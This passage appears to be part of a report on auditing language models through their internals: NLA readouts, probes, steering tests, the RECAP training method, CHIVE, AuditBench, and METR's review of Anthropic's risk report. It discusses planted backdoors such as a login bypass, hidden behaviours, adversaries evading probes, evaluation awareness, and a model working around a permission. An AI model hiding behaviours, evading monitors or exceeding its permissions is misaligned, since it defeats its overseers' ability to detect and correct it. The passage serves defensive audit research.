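The first check is to read the transcript. In the login case, the edited file shows which username gets in without a password, and no readout can improve on that. In the lineup tests from *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a judge with the transcript rejected false accounts far better than one with a readout.

A probe may help with facts that aren't in the text. In the same study, a probe detected whether a hint had caused the model's answer, information the readouts left out. But a probe needs labelled examples, which are much harder to produce for a plan nobody has thought of than for a suspected hint.

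Dingeto used probes to check an NLA's claims one by one. In the synthetic stories, a separate probe predicted each detail from the activation, and the system flagged a claim if the probe disagreed with the NLA and was more than 90 per cent confident. All 27 flags were correct, but the NLA made 733 false claims about details the model had already read. For most claims, the activation was too unclear for the probe to give a confident answer.

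Probes also go out of date as a model trains. When Dingeto continued training a small model, the accuracy of probes fitted to the earlier version fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. The activations still contained the information, and a linear adjustment to the new activations restored the probes' accuracy without new labels. An auditor who monitors a model during training would need to repeat that adjustment regularly.

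Attribution graphs can show whether a detail contributed to a particular output, as one did for the stored answer in the calculator case. But the sparse autoencoders that supply their features have unpredictable gaps, so failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Checking the training data can sometimes settle where a behaviour came from. An early version of Opus 4.6 would sometimes work out the right answer to a problem, such as 24, and then repeatedly write 48 instead. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer from its training data, and used NLAs to investigate. As with the replies in Russian, the readouts were useful because they gave the researchers something specific to search for.

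### Editing a readout and steering with it

An auditor can also test a readout by editing it and steering the model with the difference between the edited and original versions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in the rabbit-and-mouse and reward experiments.

A readout can fail this kind of test and still be true. Adding the difference changed Opus 4.6's rhyme, but replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, where the researchers had an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. Their NLA for Opus 4.6 may have been reading the wrong layer.

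A successful steering test can also mislead, because part of the effect may come from disrupting the model instead of replacing one plan with another. Strong steering eliminated "rabbit" from the poem, but fewer than 80 per cent of the new endings used "mouse" or "house", and some were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

How much an edit's effect shows therefore depends heavily on what the auditor compares it with. The reward experiment used a random vector, which is a fairly weak comparison because a random vector has no particular meaning, and almost any meaningful change might have a larger effect. In a harder comparison, on competition mathematics problems, edits borrowed from other problems worked almost as well as edits to a problem's own readout.

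Successful steering also shows only that the model responds to the vector, not that the verbalizer found the reward in the original activation. The reconstructor can turn any text into a vector, including text an auditor invented. If an auditor wrote "even numbers are rewarded" and "even numbers are penalized" by hand, the difference between the two reconstructions might steer the model just as well. Auditors could test how much the real readout contributes by comparing its steering effect with that of handwritten readouts.

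### Training the target model to stay readable

All these checks take the target model as it is, so they can't recover a detail from an activation that doesn't hold it in readable form. Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the target model so that its activations keep chosen details readable.

During training, Dingeto attaches small linear predictors to one of the model's layers. Each predictor tries to recover chosen content from the activation, such as whether a certain word appeared in the recent text. The model then trains on both tasks together:

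total loss = next-token loss + w × predictor loss

The weight w sets how much readability counts. For the evaluation, Dingeto trains new probes and new NLAs afterwards instead of reusing the predictors, in case the model has become readable only to those predictors.

In the synthetic stories, the new NLAs stated the chosen details correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared in any of the five runs. The method increased next-token loss by 0.001 nats (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit), which lowers the probability the model typically gives the correct next token by about 0.1 per cent.

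The results for Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, were more mixed. Dingeto chose 64 common words to keep readable:

| Measure | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUC for detecting the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of the words stated by a new NLA that were true | 6% | 44–46% |
| Share of the words present that the NLA stated | 7% | 29% |
| Probe's AUC for separating the NLA's true claims from false ones | 0.82 | 0.96 |
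| The same, after an adversary rewrites the claims | 0.51 | 0.95 |

The NLA was still wrong more often than right. The main benefit was that a probe could catch its errors. In the last row, the adversary replaced a true word with a false one chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. This avoided about 87 per cent of the penalty for a random false word, so the score was almost useless as a test of truth, but the probe still caught most of the false words.

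Keeping 64 words readable raised the model's loss by about 0.010 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1 per cent, though the true effect could be zero. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers that probability by 13 to 18 per cent. That would be a very large drop in performance for a commercial model.

The protection covers only the chosen words. For other words, probes did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. Most of the gain also disappeared after 250 steps of further training without the predictors, though applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it. To catch the login backdoor this way, the developer would have had to decide in advance to keep usernames readable, and to keep them readable through every later stage of training.

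RECAP also can't show that the model uses the information it stores. When Dingeto altered the layer that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour hardly changed. A model could store readable information in one place but produce its behaviour through computation elsewhere.

### Whether decoders add anything to the transcript

A readout can pass several of these checks and still give the auditor no new information. *Would this change your answer?* introduced CHIVE, a way to measure this using experiments on ordinary behaviour instead of planted flaws.

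CHIVE first runs a model 30 times on each of a large set of prompts. An AI investigator then looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. In one case, Gemma kept making the same coding error, and the explanation was that a function's misleading parameter names caused it. If so, renaming the parameters should stop the error, which is easy to test.

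The researchers then gave another AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the transcript and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the agents with these tools beat the agent that had only the transcript, across two target models and three families of agent.

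The tools sometimes helped. For the coding error, the NLA's readout described "generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed the agent to the misleading names. But other cases offset these successes, because the tool missed the relevant information or sent the agent in the wrong direction. The outputs nearly always described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were usually visible in the transcript anyway, but almost never described one as causing the other.

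There are reasons not to read too much into this result. Most of the behaviours were simple, and a model may represent a scheme to fool a grader more distinctly than it represents a coding mistake. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed rather than what it would do if the prompt were different. The researchers, who work with Anthropic, still think the tools can be valuable for finding out what a model believed.

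Claims about a model's beliefs often depend on a prediction about how it would have acted if it had believed something else. For instance, Anthropic has reported that a model considered its workaround for a permission legitimate, which is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. The researchers conclude that causal claims from such tools are only suggestive until someone tests them with an experiment. They also note that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards don't compare the readouts with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone, so it is hard to know how much the readouts contributed.

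Tests on planted flaws give a slightly better result. Anthropic's *AuditBench* has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which an AI agent investigated using 13 sets of tools. The most effective tools had a second model write varied prompts for the target, and didn't use activations. Tools that read the target's internals helped mainly with the easier targets. Tools that produced accurate evidence often failed to improve the agent's conclusions, because the agent underused them or couldn't distinguish useful evidence from noise.

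Even an improvement in detecting planted flaws can be misleading if good prompting would have revealed the same flaws. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues address this in *Pando* by training some models to explain their hidden rule honestly, some to give no explanation and some to give a false one. The last two groups test a decoder better because an auditor can't get the answer just by asking.

### How to word a finding

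The people who decide whether to release a model will probably see a summary of the readouts, and its wording affects what they conclude. If they read that a screen "catches 80 per cent of dangerous transcripts", they may assume that a flagged transcript is 80 per cent likely to be dangerous, though in the earlier example the likelihood was 9 per cent.

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this kind of mistake because it holds that people tend to base decisions on the simplest gist they can extract from a number. David Broniatowski, who has applied the theory to automated systems, argued in 2021 that people find a system's output interpretable when it conveys a gist that helps them decide.

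*Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* tested this with 205 online workers. Each used a tool that reports how a link spreads on social media, and judged whether the link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. Everyone read how the tool calculates its figures. A randomly chosen group also read a section called "The Bottom Line", which explained what a high or low figure meant.

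The explanation helped people distinguish a link with clear signs of coordination from one with none. It also made them more suspicious of a third link with mixed evidence, which they didn't rate significantly differently from the one with clear signs. This fits the theory, since "possibly coordinated" and "definitely coordinated" share the gist that there is some sign of a campaign. The study is modest evidence because the effect was fairly small, there were only three links, and people with the extra section had more to read.

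This suggests that a bottom line helps in an audit, but that readers can easily take "possible" to mean "yes". A summary such as "readouts show possible concealment" invites that mistake. A better summary of the login case would be: "The new code lets one user in without a password. We don't know whether the model did this deliberately. Security appears in the readouts, but it would also appear if the model were making an honest repair." This gives the reader a gist that matches the evidence and the exact detail that matters most.

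### What current audits can support

Decision-makers also have to judge whether the evidence as a whole is enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears across many situations. The argument rests partly on Anthropic's own assessments of the models' behaviour. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

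In October, the evaluation group METR published its assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because training or safeguards had made them safe. They described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

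METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. The review covers the whole argument, and readouts are only one kind of evidence in that argument.

Companies other than Anthropic face this difficulty too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

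Better readouts could help with that problem by showing when a model recognises a benchmark. They can't yet replace METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low, and that reason gets weaker as models become more capable.
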